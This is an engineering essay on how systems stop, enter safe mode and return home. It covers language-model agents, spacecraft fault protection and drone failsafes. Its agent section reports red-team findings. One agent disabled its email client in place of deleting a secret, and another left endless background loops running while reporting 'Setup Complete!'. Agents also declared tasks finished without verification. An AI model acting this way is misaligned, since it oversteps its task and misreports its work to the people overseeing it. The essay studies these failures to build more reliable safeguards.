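Having two units gave no protection because the same software error disabled both. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* called for alignment to stop immediately after lift-off, for no software function to run in flight unless the rocket needed it, and for sensors to keep sending their best available data. Shutting down a faulty unit can be reasonable if a healthy one remains, but the rocket could not fly without any attitude data. Attitude measurement therefore had to be fail-operational, although alignment did not.

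### Software agents that stop too early

A language-model agent usually ends its task by writing that it has finished. This is weak evidence that the task is complete, because the same model did the work and may have misunderstood the request. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to keep a secret but had no tool for deleting the email that contained it. The agent disabled its email client without reliably checking that the information was gone.

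Unfinished work often produces no error message, so the absence of an error does not establish success. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for systems in which several agents work together, found that faulty runs often complete without any clear error signal.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, the most detailed classification of these failures, developed from records of running multi-agent systems. Four of its fourteen failure modes directly concern how a task ends. The shares below come from the latest version, which covers 1,642 runs.

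| Failure mode | What happens | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of termination conditions | The agents do not recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Premature termination | The agents stop before the task is complete | 6.2% |
| No or incomplete verification | The agents check the result partly or not at all | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | The agents check the result and accept a wrong one | 9.1% |

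Failing to recognise the end is twice as common as premature termination. But poor verification can also end a task too early, because the agents accept work that still needs correction. If the two kinds of verification failure count as early endings along with premature termination, the three make up 23.5 per cent of the failures, nearly twice the share for missing the end. These are shares of the recorded failures, so they do not give the probability that an agent will fail in a particular way. *Maat* (2026), a proposal for supervising groups of agents, notes that the shares also vary between versions of the study. An earlier version put verification failures at 21.3 per cent.

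Cemri and colleagues also tried a remedy. They added a check against the task's objective to ChatDev, a system whose agents play roles in a software company, and reported a 15.6% gain in task success. This suggests that checking the result against the original request is worthwhile, but we can't tell from one system how large the benefit would be in others.

Agents that work for different parties can also stop too early by filing their result while a request is still outstanding. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes this failure and matches it to premature termination in MAST. A simple safeguard is to keep a list of open requests and record success only once each has been answered or has passed a deadline.

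### Software agents that run on

*Agents of Chaos* also contains some of the clearest examples of agents that leave work running. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make agents misbehave in an isolated environment where the agents had email, chat accounts and command-line access. In one group of tests, the researchers tried to trap Ash and Flux, two agents running on the model Kimi K2.5, in endless loops.

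The first attempt failed. A researcher asked Ash to keep looking for recently modified files until nothing had changed. Ash checked at increasing intervals for about three minutes and then stopped.

Next, the researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to watch that same file for staleness, so each check would change the file being checked. Ash started two background scripts that looped forever, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked about doing the same for ten files, Ash listed problems such as wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop, but it left the existing scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

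In another test, a researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with a comment and a further question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Flux also scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

Token use was low, at fewer than 7,000 a day, and the instruction had no stopping point. The test therefore shows only that the agents accepted a task without an end condition, not that they overlooked one. The background scripts are more worrying because they could keep running after the conversation had ended and everyone believed the job was done.

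The researchers themselves had trouble recognising a runaway loop. The tests followed an incident in which an owner saw two agents exchanging messages, panicked and took one down. A person had in fact been prompting the agents every few messages.

Ash also showed that announcing an end does not change the operating mode. During an argument with a researcher, it wrote "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times but replied whenever someone new addressed it. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash had no way to filter incoming messages or halt its own processing.

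Similar problems occur outside the laboratory. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in working systems, including runaway loops and unlimited retries. The catalogue covers only known incidents, so we can't tell from it how common they are among all agents in use.

### Building a reliable end

Ordinary code can take over much of the work of ending a task from the language model. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a paper on agents that investigate chains of cause and effect, proposes that code track progress, decide when to stop and verify the result, while the model handles the causal reasoning. The paper predicts that this change will eliminate categories that account for about two-thirds of the failures in MAST. That seems too optimistic, because code still needs a correct criterion. Mars Polar Lander's shutdown logic was ordinary code, and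 it probably failed because it accepted an old signal.

A good criterion for completion uses evidence that could contradict the system's own report of its work. For the inspection drone, a separate program can open the stored photographs and compare them with the list of equipment. For a coding agent, the separate program can run tests that the agent did not write and cannot edit. The check should begin only when the result could plausibly exist, and it should use evidence from the current attempt so that the program doesn't count yesterday's photographs toward today's inspection.

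The time limit should run outside the agent, so that a stuck agent cannot disable it. It also has to cover everything the agent starts. One method is to give each background process an expiry date, after which the operating system stops it unless someone renews it. When the task ends, a supervising program can list the remaining processes and either stop each one or assign it to a named person. *Maat* proposes monitoring agents and cutting them off when they behave abnormally, but it presents this as a conceptual answer to premature termination and unhealthy execution and does not claim to have solved either. Time limits in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, need separate treatment because they can change what the system learns.

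The system needs a defined operating mode for each way the mission can end. The drone should start returning once the inspection has succeeded, failed or run out of time. If an operator cancels the inspection, the drone should return unless the operator orders something else. A software agent can go to standby once its scheduled jobs and background processes have stopped. In standby, it should do nothing more on the old task but still be able to receive a new one.

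## Standby: safe mode in spacecraft

A spacecraft has to stay partly active in safe mode, its form of standby. Without heaters, its fuel may freeze, and it may then be unable to correct its *attitude*, the direction in which it points. If it can't, its antenna drifts away from Earth and operators can no longer reach it. In safe mode the craft therefore does no mission work, but it keeps controlling its power, temperature and attitude and listening for commands.

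### Entering safe mode

Morgan (2011), in *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight*, describes how safe mode works on craft from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). The details differ between missions, but an entry usually includes these steps:

1. The computer cancels the stored command sequence, a timed list of instructions that may cover several weeks. A later instruction could otherwise turn the craft the wrong way or switch an instrument back on.
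2. It sheds loads, which means that it turns off the instruments and any other equipment the craft can do without.
3. It points the solar panels at the Sun, which is an easy target because a simple sensor can find it.
4. It keeps the temperature within limits, partly by choosing an attitude that neither overheats nor chills sensitive parts. Heaters may have to replace the warmth of instruments that are now off.
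5. It switches to a low-gain antenna, whose wide beam can reach Earth even if the craft points only roughly in the right direction.
6. It waits for operators.

Cassini, which orbited Saturn from 2004, had no solar panels because it ran on the heat of radioactive material. Its safe mode still used the Sun as a reference and pointed the main antenna at it. Seen from Saturn, Earth is never more than about six degrees from the Sun, so a wide beam aimed at the Sun also covers Earth.

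The wide beam makes communication slow. In safe mode Cassini sent 5 bits per second, so a message of 1,000 characters would have taken almost half an hour.

A damaged spacecraft sometimes can't both protect its hardware and keep its radio working in both directions. NASA JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995) puts the hardware first, the link from Earth second and the link to Earth third. Putting the link from Earth ahead of the link to Earth makes sense because operators can still try to repair a craft that receives commands but can't reply, while they can only monitor one that transmits but can't receive.

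### Fault monitors and escalating responses

A *fault monitor* is software or hardware that compares a measurement with a threshold. Many monitors also have a *persistence filter*, which counts consecutive bad readings so that a brief disturbance does not trigger a response. But a faulty sensor can give several wrong readings in a row, as with touchdown sensors. NASA JPL therefore asks for simultaneous independent detections if a sensor error could trigger a severe response, such as using a lot of fuel or making an irreversible hardware change.

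When a fault occurs, a spacecraft should first try the mildest response that might work. *Integrating Reliability Engineering with Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems* (Jones, Fretz and colleagues, 2019) describes this approach on Parker Solar Probe, a NASA craft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. If the software can trace a fault to one subsystem, it deals with it there and the craft stays in its operational mode. Each of nine critical conditions puts the craft into one of three safe modes. Seven of the conditions concern power, temperature or exposure to the Sun, one concerns the processor and one concerns lost commands.

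Low voltage needs its own response because the main computer may lose power before it can start safe mode. If one of Cassini's three generators short-circuited, the power subsystem would isolate all three, shed loads, restore the voltage and turn the essential equipment back on. The main computer would then reconnect the working generators and enter safe mode.

A spacecraft's computer also restarts in stages. NASA's *Initialization*, a page of software design principles, requires each new attempt to rely on less saved information than the last, because that information may have caused the crash. The final stage runs a minimal version of the software that can keep the craft safe and receive commands. Some missions have carried a separate version that can run without the file system. After Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter launched, engineers found that a solar flare could corrupt all the identical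 copies of its file system, which could have ended the mission if the craft had needed those files to enter safe mode.

### The command-loss timer

A spacecraft's fault monitors may not detect a broken receiver. The craft can't distinguish a broken receiver from a week in which controllers send no commands, so designers give it a *command-loss timer*. Cassini's timer counted down from several days, and each command received from Earth reset it. If it reached zero, the software treated the craft as unable to receive commands and began changing the equipment that might be at fault.

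According to Morgan, Cassini's software first switched to a spare oscillator and put the craft in safe mode, then waited 15 hours for operators to make contact. After that, it swapped radio units and antennas in groups, five to seven hours apart. A radio signal took about three hours to travel from Earth to Saturn and back, so each pause left time for at least one full exchange. After about five days and 20 hours, Cassini would switch to its backup computer, which would begin the series again.

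Morgan explains in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* that JPL's fault responses stop after their final action, because a false alarm could otherwise keep them running forever. The command-loss response is an exception, because stopping would leave the spacecraft permanently out of contact. It continues until a command arrives, and the spacecraft then keeps the equipment configuration that worked.

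A short timer may expire during an ordinary gap in communication and make the craft swap healthy equipment, while a long one delays the search for a working radio. Operators have to send a command before the timer expires, even if they need nothing from the craft.

### Two weeks without help

NASA JPL's main rule is that, outside critical events, fault protection must put the craft in a "safe, commandable state" that can last for a reasonable period, typically two weeks. Onboard software handles a fault if operators can't practically respond or if the fault needs action within that period, and operators handle the rest.

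The JPL principles that NASA quotes also give 14 days as typical, though a project can choose another figure to suit its radio contact schedule. One missed contact should not create an emergency. The craft's signal may be intermittent, but its timing must be predictable so that operators know when to listen.

A craft in safe mode must also be able to detect and respond to another fault. JPL reasons that an operator's mistake may have triggered safe mode, and that the craft should still be able to survive a fault while it waits for help.

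To keep the software manageable, NASA JPL lets designers assume that a second fault will not occur until the response to the first is complete. It also does not usually require protection against operator or design errors. These simplifications are reasonable, but such errors can disable safe mode itself. An investigation found that NASA's Lewis satellite was lost because its safe mode was technically flawed. Its operators had relied on this unproven mode and had not monitored the craft adequately.

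### When stopping would lose the mission

A craft arriving at a planet has to fire its engine at the right time to enter orbit. If it shuts down the engine and waits for instructions, it will usually fly past the planet, possibly undamaged. A lander that stops its descent engines in mid-air will crash. During such *critical events*, NASA JPL puts completing the event ahead of the safety of the craft, which is the reverse of the usual priority.

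During an event such as an orbit-insertion burn, the craft still responds to faults, but it has to restore whatever the event needs in time. If the main computer resets, for example, the craft has to recover or use another computer and continue the burn. Operators can't do this for it. Cassini's signals took well over an hour to reach Earth from Saturn, so a fault could have ruined its burn before anyone knew about it.

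In the software Morgan describes, a command sequence continues during a fault response if the response does not interfere with it. If they conflict, the software cancels an ordinary sequence and does not restart it. It pauses a critical sequence until the response is complete, then resumes it.

The exception is risky because a craft that ignores a real fault may destroy itself, so designers limit it to the critical event, after which safety comes first again. The command sequence can disable particular monitors whose false alarms would interrupt the event, but NASA JPL generally aims to leave monitors enabled for the entire mission because someone might forget to turn one back on.

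Designers can also keep the list of critical events short. Parker Solar Probe has only one critical sequence, which begins when it separates from its rocket. The craft then has to stop any rotation, open its solar panels and start its cooling system before its battery runs low. Its passes close to the Sun are not on the list, presumably because protecting the craft from direct sunlight matters more than the measurements from any one of its 24 planned passes.

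### NEAR: an aborted burn

Whether an event is critical depends largely on whether there will be another chance. NASA's NEAR probe did get another chance after aborting a burn on 20 December 1998. The burn was meant to last 15 minutes and help the probe catch up with the asteroid Eros, but the main engine shut down within a fraction of a second.

Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues (1999), in *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998*, traced the shutdown to a threshold that was too low. The software aborted a burn if sideways acceleration exceeded 0.10 metres per second squared, and the normal jolt of engine start-up probably exceeded 0.15. The software averaged four readings, but at 100 readings a second these covered only 40 milliseconds. The review board concluded that the software should have ignored the accelerometers during start-up, or at least used a higher threshold or more filtering.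 A similar jolt had appeared in the engine's only previous firing, but the team had not recognised its importance.

The abort should have put NEAR safely on standby, but the script for an aborted burn lacked a command, and this error led to a loss of attitude control. The team had not fully tested the script on its testbed, according to the NASA Office of Logic Design. Controllers lost contact 37 seconds after the engine fired and did not regain it for 27 hours. During this time NEAR fired its thrusters thousands of times and used 29 kilograms of fuel.

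NEAR eventually stabilised in its lowest safe mode, in which its solar panels face the Sun while it rotates around the line to the Sun once every three hours. The rotation sweeps its antenna beam around the sky, so the craft can make contact without data on Earth's direction. Operators picked up the signal and, on the second turn, commanded the craft to stop rotating.

The board ran more than 128 simulations but could not reproduce the whole episode. It found software errors that could have worsened the problem, but these did not fully explain why the craft took so long to regain control. Fault protection had kept the battery from draining completely, though it may also have prolonged the recovery.

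A second burn on 3 January 1999 put NEAR back on course. It reached Eros 13 months late, with enough fuel for the original mission but little or no margin. It then spent a year in orbit (Santo, 2002, *NEAR Spacecraft Flight System Performance*).

### Mars Global Surveyor: a safe attitude that was unsafe

Mars Global Surveyor's protective mode caused the loss of the spacecraft after ten years of operation. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), a preliminary report by an internal review board, traces the failure to June 2006, when operators tried to correct a trivial inconsistency. They had entered the antenna's pointing direction with slightly different precision in two redundant control systems. When they tried to make the values match, they wrote the new data to the wrong memory addresses.

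This corrupted two settings. One limited the movement of the solar panels, and the other determined where the craft pointed its main antenna in contingency mode, the protective mode it entered after certain faults. The second error could go unnoticed because the craft did not use that setting in normal operation.

On 2 November 2006, a routine command drove a solar panel against its mechanical stop. The software classified the panel as stuck and turned the craft to a contingency attitude, which exposed one of its two batteries directly to the Sun. The battery overheated. The power software wrongly registered the heat as overcharging and cut off charging early on each orbit. The other battery could not power the craft alone.

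Operators might have been able to intervene if they had known about the battery, but the wrong setting pointed the antenna away from Earth. Both batteries were probably empty within 12 hours, or within 11 according to NASA JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss*.

The board found that the team had followed its procedures but that the procedures were inadequate. It wanted periodic reviews of whether the control settings still suited the craft. These reviews should include settings used only in an emergency, because normal operation will not reveal errors in them. The designer also has to check that a protective attitude does not expose any component, including the batteries, to damaging sunlight.

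### SOHO: leaving safe mode too soon

SOHO, a solar observatory run by NASA and the European Space Agency, was in good working order on 24 June 1998. About five and a half hours after it first entered its protective mode that day, operators lost contact with it. In *SOHO Mission Interruption Joint NASA/ESA Investigation Board Final Report*, Trella, Greenfield and colleagues (1998) found no fault in the spacecraft and attributed the loss to errors on the ground.

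The protective mode used thrusters and Sun sensors to keep SOHO facing the Sun. A Sun sensor can't detect rolling around the line to the Sun, so the mode also needed a gyroscope. SOHO had three for this purpose:

- Gyro A controlled roll in the protective mode.
- Gyro B detected excessive roll.
- Gyro C controlled roll when the main attitude computer was using the thrusters.

Operators sometimes stopped gyro A to reduce wear. An onboard function was supposed to restart it if SOHO entered the protective mode, but a revised procedure stopped the gyro without including the command that enabled this function. Nobody had used that option before 24 June.

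At 7:16 p.m. Eastern time, SOHO entered the protective mode because another procedural error had made gyro B's reading 20 times the true roll rate. Operators corrected gyro B but did not notice that gyro A had stopped. They then moved SOHO to the next recovery mode, in which the computer also used gyro A.

The computer subtracted a small drift correction, about 2.8 millionths of a radian per second, from gyro A's reading. Because the gyro had stopped and always read zero, the computer took the correction for a slow roll. Over 15 minutes, this added up to an apparent error of about 0.0026 radians, or 0.15 degrees. The thrusters fired to remove the error, which made the craft actually roll. Gyro A still read zero, so the computer kept firing them.

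Gyro B correctly detected the roll, and SOHO entered the protective mode again at 10:35 p.m. The two gyros now gave different readings. Operators decided gyro B was faulty and switched it off, which removed the protection against excessive roll. They then tried the same recovery. The roll grew until SOHO could no longer point steadily at the Sun, and contact ended at 12:43 a.m.

The protective mode could keep SOHO safe for at least 48 hours. Operators began the first recovery about two hours after entry and the second after only 46 minutes. They did not examine three sets of measurements that SOHO had stored just before the first entry, although their instructions required it and the data would have shown that gyro A was not spinning. They also did not hold the formal review normally required before declaring an important component faulty.

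SOHO's operators hurried because their schedule was crowded, and experience had made them overconfident. In March 1998, a similar shortcut had sent the spacecraft back into its protective mode without lasting harm.

Radar located SOHO in late July, and engineers restored contact in August. They had to thaw its frozen fuel before pointing it at the Sun again in September.

### Recovering and returning to work

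To bring a spacecraft out of safe mode, operators normally check its condition, identify which monitor triggered the response, and find and correct the cause. They can then restore the equipment and start a command sequence. Resuming work requires a new decision, as it does for a machine after an emergency stop.

The SOHO operators also needed to check what equipment the next mode depended on before each recovery step. They had corrected the reading that triggered the first entry into safe mode, but the next mode used a gyro that was not running. If two instruments disagree, operators should look for other evidence before switching one off. On SOHO, the thruster firings and the Sun-sensor readings both suggested that gyro A was wrong.

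Engineers need data to diagnose a fault, so NASA JPL requires the craft to record measurements before, during and after a fault response, and to prevent the response from overwriting them. Recording may not be enough. NEAR lost its detailed recordings when low voltage switched off the recorder. SOHO kept the crucial data, but its old control centre couldn't display them conveniently.

Safe mode has a cost even if nothing else goes wrong, because the craft stops collecting data and may miss a manoeuvre. Morgan lists six entries on Cassini between its launch in 1997 and 2011:

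| Date | Cause |
|---|---|
| March 1998 | A spare star sensor was out of alignment with the main one |
| January 1999 | An attitude-control setting was too sensitive |
| May 2001 | Operators left a data setting out of a command sequence |
| May 2003 | Operators left a pointing direction out of a command sequence |
| September 2007 | A cosmic ray caused a radio amplifier to switch off |
| November 2010 | A cosmic ray corrupted a command, and the craft switched computers |

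None of these entries resulted from a worn-out component. Better checking might have prevented the two operator errors, but a designer can't stop every cosmic ray. NASA JPL therefore requires that an entry without a real fault not endanger the craft or its mission, although this is only a goal during critical events. Raising a threshold would reduce false alarms but could delay the response to a real fault.

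A long wait in safe mode can also disrupt a mission. Cassini's designers originally allowed two weeks for recovery, but at Saturn the spacecraft needed three course corrections on each orbit, and a long pause could have taken it off its planned route. Engineers therefore added a response that switched to a faster link one hour after the craft entered safe mode. This raised the data rate to Earth from 5 to 1,896 bits per second, so operators could get the data for a diagnosis much sooner.

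New Horizons, NASA's Pluto probe, had an even tighter deadline. On 4 July 2015, ten days before its only pass of Pluto, its main computer overloaded while compressing data and storing the flyby commands at the same time. The craft switched to its backup computer and entered safe mode. Each exchange with Earth took about nine hours, and the flyby sequence had to start on 7 July. The team found the cause, gave up some minor observations to concentrate on the recovery, and started the sequence on time. New Horizons passed Pluto on 14 July as planned.

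## Return to base: energy reserves and lost links

A spacecraft can often wait in safe mode for two weeks, but a hovering drone can wait only minutes, so it usually has to go somewhere. Returning to base is a second mission that begins when something has gone wrong with the first. It requires enough energy for the trip, a reliable position estimate, a clear path and a usable place to land, and the original problem may already have removed one of these. For example, a drone whose satellite receiver has failed may have plenty of energy but no way to find its dock.

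### How much energy to keep

Suppose the inspection drone has to photograph a power line 3 kilometres from its dock. The energy it must hold back for the return is

*E* = *m* × *P* × *d* / *v* + *L*

where *P* is the power it uses in flight, *d* the distance home, *v* its speed over the ground, *m* a safety margin and *L* the energy for landing. Dividing the distance by the ground speed gives the flight time, and multiplying this by the power gives the energy.

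The drone flies at an airspeed of 12 metres per second and uses 400 watts. In still air, the flight home takes 250 seconds and 27.8 watt-hours (Wh). Against a headwind of 5 metres per second, the ground speed drops to 7 metres per second, so the same flight takes 429 seconds and 47.6 Wh. With a 20 per cent margin and 6 Wh for landing, the reserve is 1.2 × 47.6 + 6, or 63.1 Wh.

Many drones instead turn back when the battery reaches a fixed percentage. With a 200 Wh battery and a threshold of 25 per cent, this drone turns back with 50 Wh left. It would reach the dock with only 2.4 Wh, less than half of what it needs to land. But at 1 kilometre from the dock, in the same wind, it needs a reserve of only 25 Wh, so turning back at 50 Wh wastes almost four minutes of useful flight. In this wind, the fixed threshold is sufficient up to about 2.3 kilometres from the dock.

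A strong headwind sharply increases the energy needed to return. In a headwind of 10 metres per second, the drone's ground speed would be 2 metres per second, and the flight home would take 167 Wh. The energy used on the way out poorly predicts the energy needed to return, because a headwind on the return was a tailwind on the way out. With a tailwind of 5 metres per second, the drone would have reached the power line on less than 20 Wh.

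The formula assumes constant power and a known wind, so a designer who expects a long climb or gusts should add energy to the reserve. The software also has to recalculate the reserve as the drone moves. Some controllers enforce it throughout the flight with a barrier function, a mathematical limit on what the controller may do.

### What triggers a return

PX4 and ArduPilot, two open-source autopilot programs used on many research and commercial drones, treat the energy reserve differently. ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe* describes fixed thresholds, with the drone reacting if the battery voltage stays below a set value for 10 seconds or if the remaining capacity falls below a set amount, for which ArduPilot suggests 20 per cent. On the example drone that would be 40 Wh, and if it turned back into the headwind at that level, its battery would run out about 500 metres short of the dock. ArduPilot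 also allows a second, lower threshold with its own action, and a reasonable setup is for the drone to return at the first and land at the second. With that setup, this drone would probably make a controlled landing in a field instead of crashing, but it would not reach the dock.

PX4 also has fixed levels, but the development version of PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes a return that accounts for distance. The software continually estimates the time needed to fly home, including climb, descent and landing, and adds a safety margin. It starts the return when the battery's remaining flight time falls to that total. Pilots of crewed aircraft call this point "bingo fuel". Once the return begins, a more favorable estimate does not cancel it, which prevents the drone from turning back and forth around the threshold.

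PX4 can return a drone when it has only just enough flight time left to reach safety, but this trigger can be missing without anyone noticing. If nobody has entered the battery's capacity, PX4 may have no estimate of remaining flight time, and then the trigger produces neither a return nor a warning. The same happens if the drone has no valid home position, or if the operator has set it to return along its mission route, because PX4 does not estimate the time for that route. The drone is then protected only by the fixed battery levels. In one release, PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* gives return as the default action for this trigger, but in the development version the operator has to choose a battery option that includes it. An operator who updates the software should therefore check that the return still works.

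Other triggers include high wind, a boundary violation and a maximum flight time. For most of them, PX4 first holds position for a set number of seconds so that the operator can intervene. If two failures call for different actions, PX4 takes the more severe one. From least to most severe, the actions are hold, return, land, stop the motors and terminate the flight. This rule is simple and predictable, but the more severe action is not always safer. For example, a drone over a lake that receives one trigger for return and another for landing would land in the water.

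### The flight home

The table shows how the two programs bring a multicopter home, using their standard settings where these exist.

| Step | PX4 | ArduPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Home or a rally point, whichever is closer | Home, or the closest rally point if the operator has set any |
| Climb | To 60 metres, unless already higher or close to the destination | To 15 metres, unless already higher or close to the destination |
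| Route | Around forbidden areas if the software finds a way, otherwise straight | Straight, unless the operator turns on path planning |
| Arrival | Descends to 30 metres, then lands | Pauses above the destination, then lands or hovers at a set height |
| No usable position | Lands where it is, or descends without position control | Lands where it is |

A *rally point* is an alternative landing place that the operator has approved in advance. Both programs limit the climb when the drone is already near its destination. Without this limit, a low-battery trigger during the last few metres of a manual landing could send a heavy drone back up to its full return height. In ArduPilot's *RTL Mode* ("return to launch"), the limit is a cone above the landing place. With the standard slope of 3, a drone 10 metres away climbs to no more than 30 metres, unless another minimum requires more.

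The route depends partly on the *geofence*, a virtual boundary that the drone must not cross. According to PX4's *Return Mode (Generic Vehicle)*, recent versions keep calculating the shortest route that respects the geofence, so that one is ready when needed. If PX4 can't find such a route, for example because the destination is inside a forbidden area, the drone flies straight there. But crossing the geofence may trigger an action set by the operator, and if that action is flight termination, the drone shuts down on its way home. The designer has to check how these rules work together, even though each makes sense alone. The check should include returns that start in areas the safety margin around the geofence may have cut off, because PX4 does not look for such areas when the operator uploads the geofence.

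A drone can also follow its planned mission route home, forwards or backwards. This is useful among obstacles because the route was planned to avoid them, but it may be much longer than the direct path. One PX4 option chooses between the two directions by counting the items left in the mission plan. This count is only a rough measure of distance, since two waypoints can be 5 metres or 5 kilometres apart. ArduPilot's SmartRTL retraces the path the drone has actually flown, as long as the memory that stores it has not filled up.

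A multicopter can land on a small flat area, but a fixed-wing aircraft needs a runway or clear strip and a planned approach. If nobody has defined a landing pattern, PX4's fixed-wing aircraft circle indefinitely at the destination so that a pilot can take over. ArduPilot's *RTL Mode (Return To Launch)* likewise requires the operator to set up an automatic landing beforehand. If the pilot has lost contact, a circling aircraft will crash when its battery runs out. Return is therefore a complete fallback mode for fixed-wing aircraft only if it includes a landing.

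### When the return itself fails

The home position can be wrong. An ArduPilot multicopter normally records its home where the operator arms it (makes the motors ready to start). If it first gets a satellite fix in the air, it records that point instead, and the inspection drone might then return to a spot above a transformer. A correct home position can also become wrong if, for example, the drone took off from a boat that has since moved. In 2016 an unmanned helicopter at Ballina, Australia, lost its data link and headed for a home position that its crew had entered incorrectly, which Australian investigators identified as the reason it flew away. A simple check before take-off would compare the stored home with the current position and prevent take-off if they are more than a few metres apart.

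Obstacles are a problem because the drone often returns along a path that nobody has flown. Suppose it is photographing equipment at a height of 10 metres and a 35-metre crane stands between it and the dock. At ArduPilot's default return height of 15 metres, the drone would hit the crane unless it could sense and avoid obstacles. PX4's default of 60 metres would clear the crane. But a higher return may take the drone into the path of a helicopter or into stronger wind. If the headwind in the earlier example rose from 5 to 6 metres per second, the flight home would take another 8 Wh.

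The return height is also less exact than it appears. According to ArduPilot, its software measures altitude mainly by air pressure, so the drone's actual height shifts with the weather. Near sea level, a pressure drop of 1 hectopascal makes the drone fly about 8 metres too low, more than half of a 15-metre return height.

Loss of satellite positioning usually rules out a return. On an autonomous flight, the PX4 autopilot tries to return, then to land, and finally to descend without a position estimate, which leaves a multicopter drifting with the wind. In 2019 a survey drone flying automatically in Wallsend, England, had an error in its satellite and compass system. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that the drone reverted to a mode that needed manual control, drifted with the wind and hit the roof of a house. The pilot still had a radio link, but had to be ready to fly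 by hand for it to help.

A wrong but plausible position may be worse than no position. PX4 can compare the positions from two satellite receivers and treat a horizontal difference of more than 5 metres as a failure if it lasts for 2 seconds in flight. This check detects a faulty receiver, but the drone needs a different kind of sensor, such as a camera that tracks the ground, to detect a false signal that affects both receivers.

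### Losing the radio link

A *lost link* deprives the operator of control, although the drone may still be working perfectly. The software must detect the loss before it can respond. ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe* warns that some cheap receivers keep repeating the last stick positions after they lose the signal. The autopilot then cannot detect the loss, and if the last command was "forwards", the drone keeps flying forwards. PX4 recommends a short timeout for the same reason. At 12 metres per second, the drone flies another 12 metres without anyone controlling it for each second of delay.

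After detecting the loss, the drone can wait briefly, because many interruptions last only seconds. PX4 separates the detection period from this hold, so a designer can combine fast detection with a longer hold. At 400 watts, each minute of holding uses 6.7 Wh, which would raise the reserve in the headwind example from 63.1 to 69.8 Wh. Lengthening the hold without increasing the reserve uses up part of the safety margin.

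What a drone should do after losing its link depends on why it needs the link. If it is flying a preset route and the operator is only watching, continuing may be reasonable, although nobody can cancel the flight or warn the drone about a helicopter. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*, which covers the link to the ground control station, includes the option to continue. Holding position is useful for short interruptions, but if a building is blocking the signal, a drone that stays behind it may never regain contact. Returning takes the drone towards its operator's antenna, so the link often recovers on the way. Landing at once makes sense if the drone can't navigate or if staying in the air is dangerous.

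When the link recovers, ArduPilot stays in its fallback mode until the pilot selects another one. If the drone resumed its old mode as soon as the signal came back, a weak signal could make it switch repeatedly, and the pilot might regain control with the sticks in the wrong position. PX4 can resume the mission automatically after some faults. It does so if satellite reception recovers during the initial hold, but if the drone has already begun to return or land, it continues to do so.

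A lost-link procedure can fail too. On 2 August 2010, an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned US Navy helicopter, lost its control link during a test flight in Maryland. It was supposed to fly back to its airfield by itself, but it flew about 23 miles towards Washington and entered the city's restricted airspace before operators regained control through another ground station and brought it back. The Navy attributed the failure to a software problem. Fern, Rorie and Shively, in *UAS Contingency Management*, cite the flight as an example of an aircraft that did not follow its lost-link procedure in the way its crew expected.

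The Fire Scout had a working engine and enough fuel to return, but the return procedure failed at the only time it was needed, when nobody could correct it by radio. The software that starts the return should therefore be separate from the software most likely to fail, and operators should have a second way to reach the aircraft (in this case, the other ground station).

### Why air traffic controllers want predictable behaviour

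After a drone loses its link, an air traffic controller can still speak to its operator, but the operator can't make it turn or change height. The controller therefore has to keep other aircraft out of the drone's way and needs to know where it will go.

Fern and colleagues tested how much the procedure matters. Twelve retired controllers managed simulated traffic over Southern California, in a busy sector that many of the flights to Los Angeles pass through. One aircraft was a drone modelled on the MQ-1 Predator. In different runs, which lasted 17 minutes each, it did one of the following:

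- It flew normally.
- It lost its link and turned back after one minute.
- It lost its link and turned back after eight minutes.
- It lost its link and kept to its planned route, changing height by 1,000 feet after one minute.
- It lost oil pressure and immediately descended about 10,000 feet to an emergency landing.

The researchers expected sudden, large manoeuvres to cause more trouble. They found no significant difference in safety, efficiency or workload, even compared with normal flight. But when the controllers ranked the four emergencies by preference, they put the drone that kept to its route first, turning back after eight minutes second, turning back after one minute third and the emergency landing last.

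The experiment is too small to show that the procedures are equally safe. Aircraft came too close to each other 0.83 times per run when the drone turned back after one minute, and 0.46 times during the emergency landing. With twelve participants, that difference could be chance, but the experiment could also have missed a real difference. The controllers had on average 25 years of experience and, according to Fern and colleagues, were used to slow, unusual aircraft. Every run included a drone, so the experiment can't show how the drone's presence affected the controllers. The ranking is still useful because it fits the controllers' task. A drone that keeps to its filed route is where the controller expects it to be, and a long delay before a turn gives the controller time to clear the way.

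Small drones can't always provide that delay. Eight minutes at 400 watts uses 53 Wh, which is more than the example drone needs to fly home against the wind. A Predator can stay in the air for many hours, so eight minutes hardly affects its reserve. A small drone can instead follow a procedure its operator has filed in advance, with a fixed waiting time, route and height.

### What the rules require

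In the United States, most small commercial drones fly under the FAA's Part 107 rules. The pilot or an observer must keep the drone in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver (Badgi, *Beyond Line of Sight*, 2026). The rules do not prescribe a specific lost-link manoeuvre. The pilot must make sure that the drone will not unduly endanger people, other aircraft or property if control is lost for any reason, and must check before take-off that it has enough power for the planned flight. For flights beyond visual range, the FAA can attach more specific conditions to the waiver.

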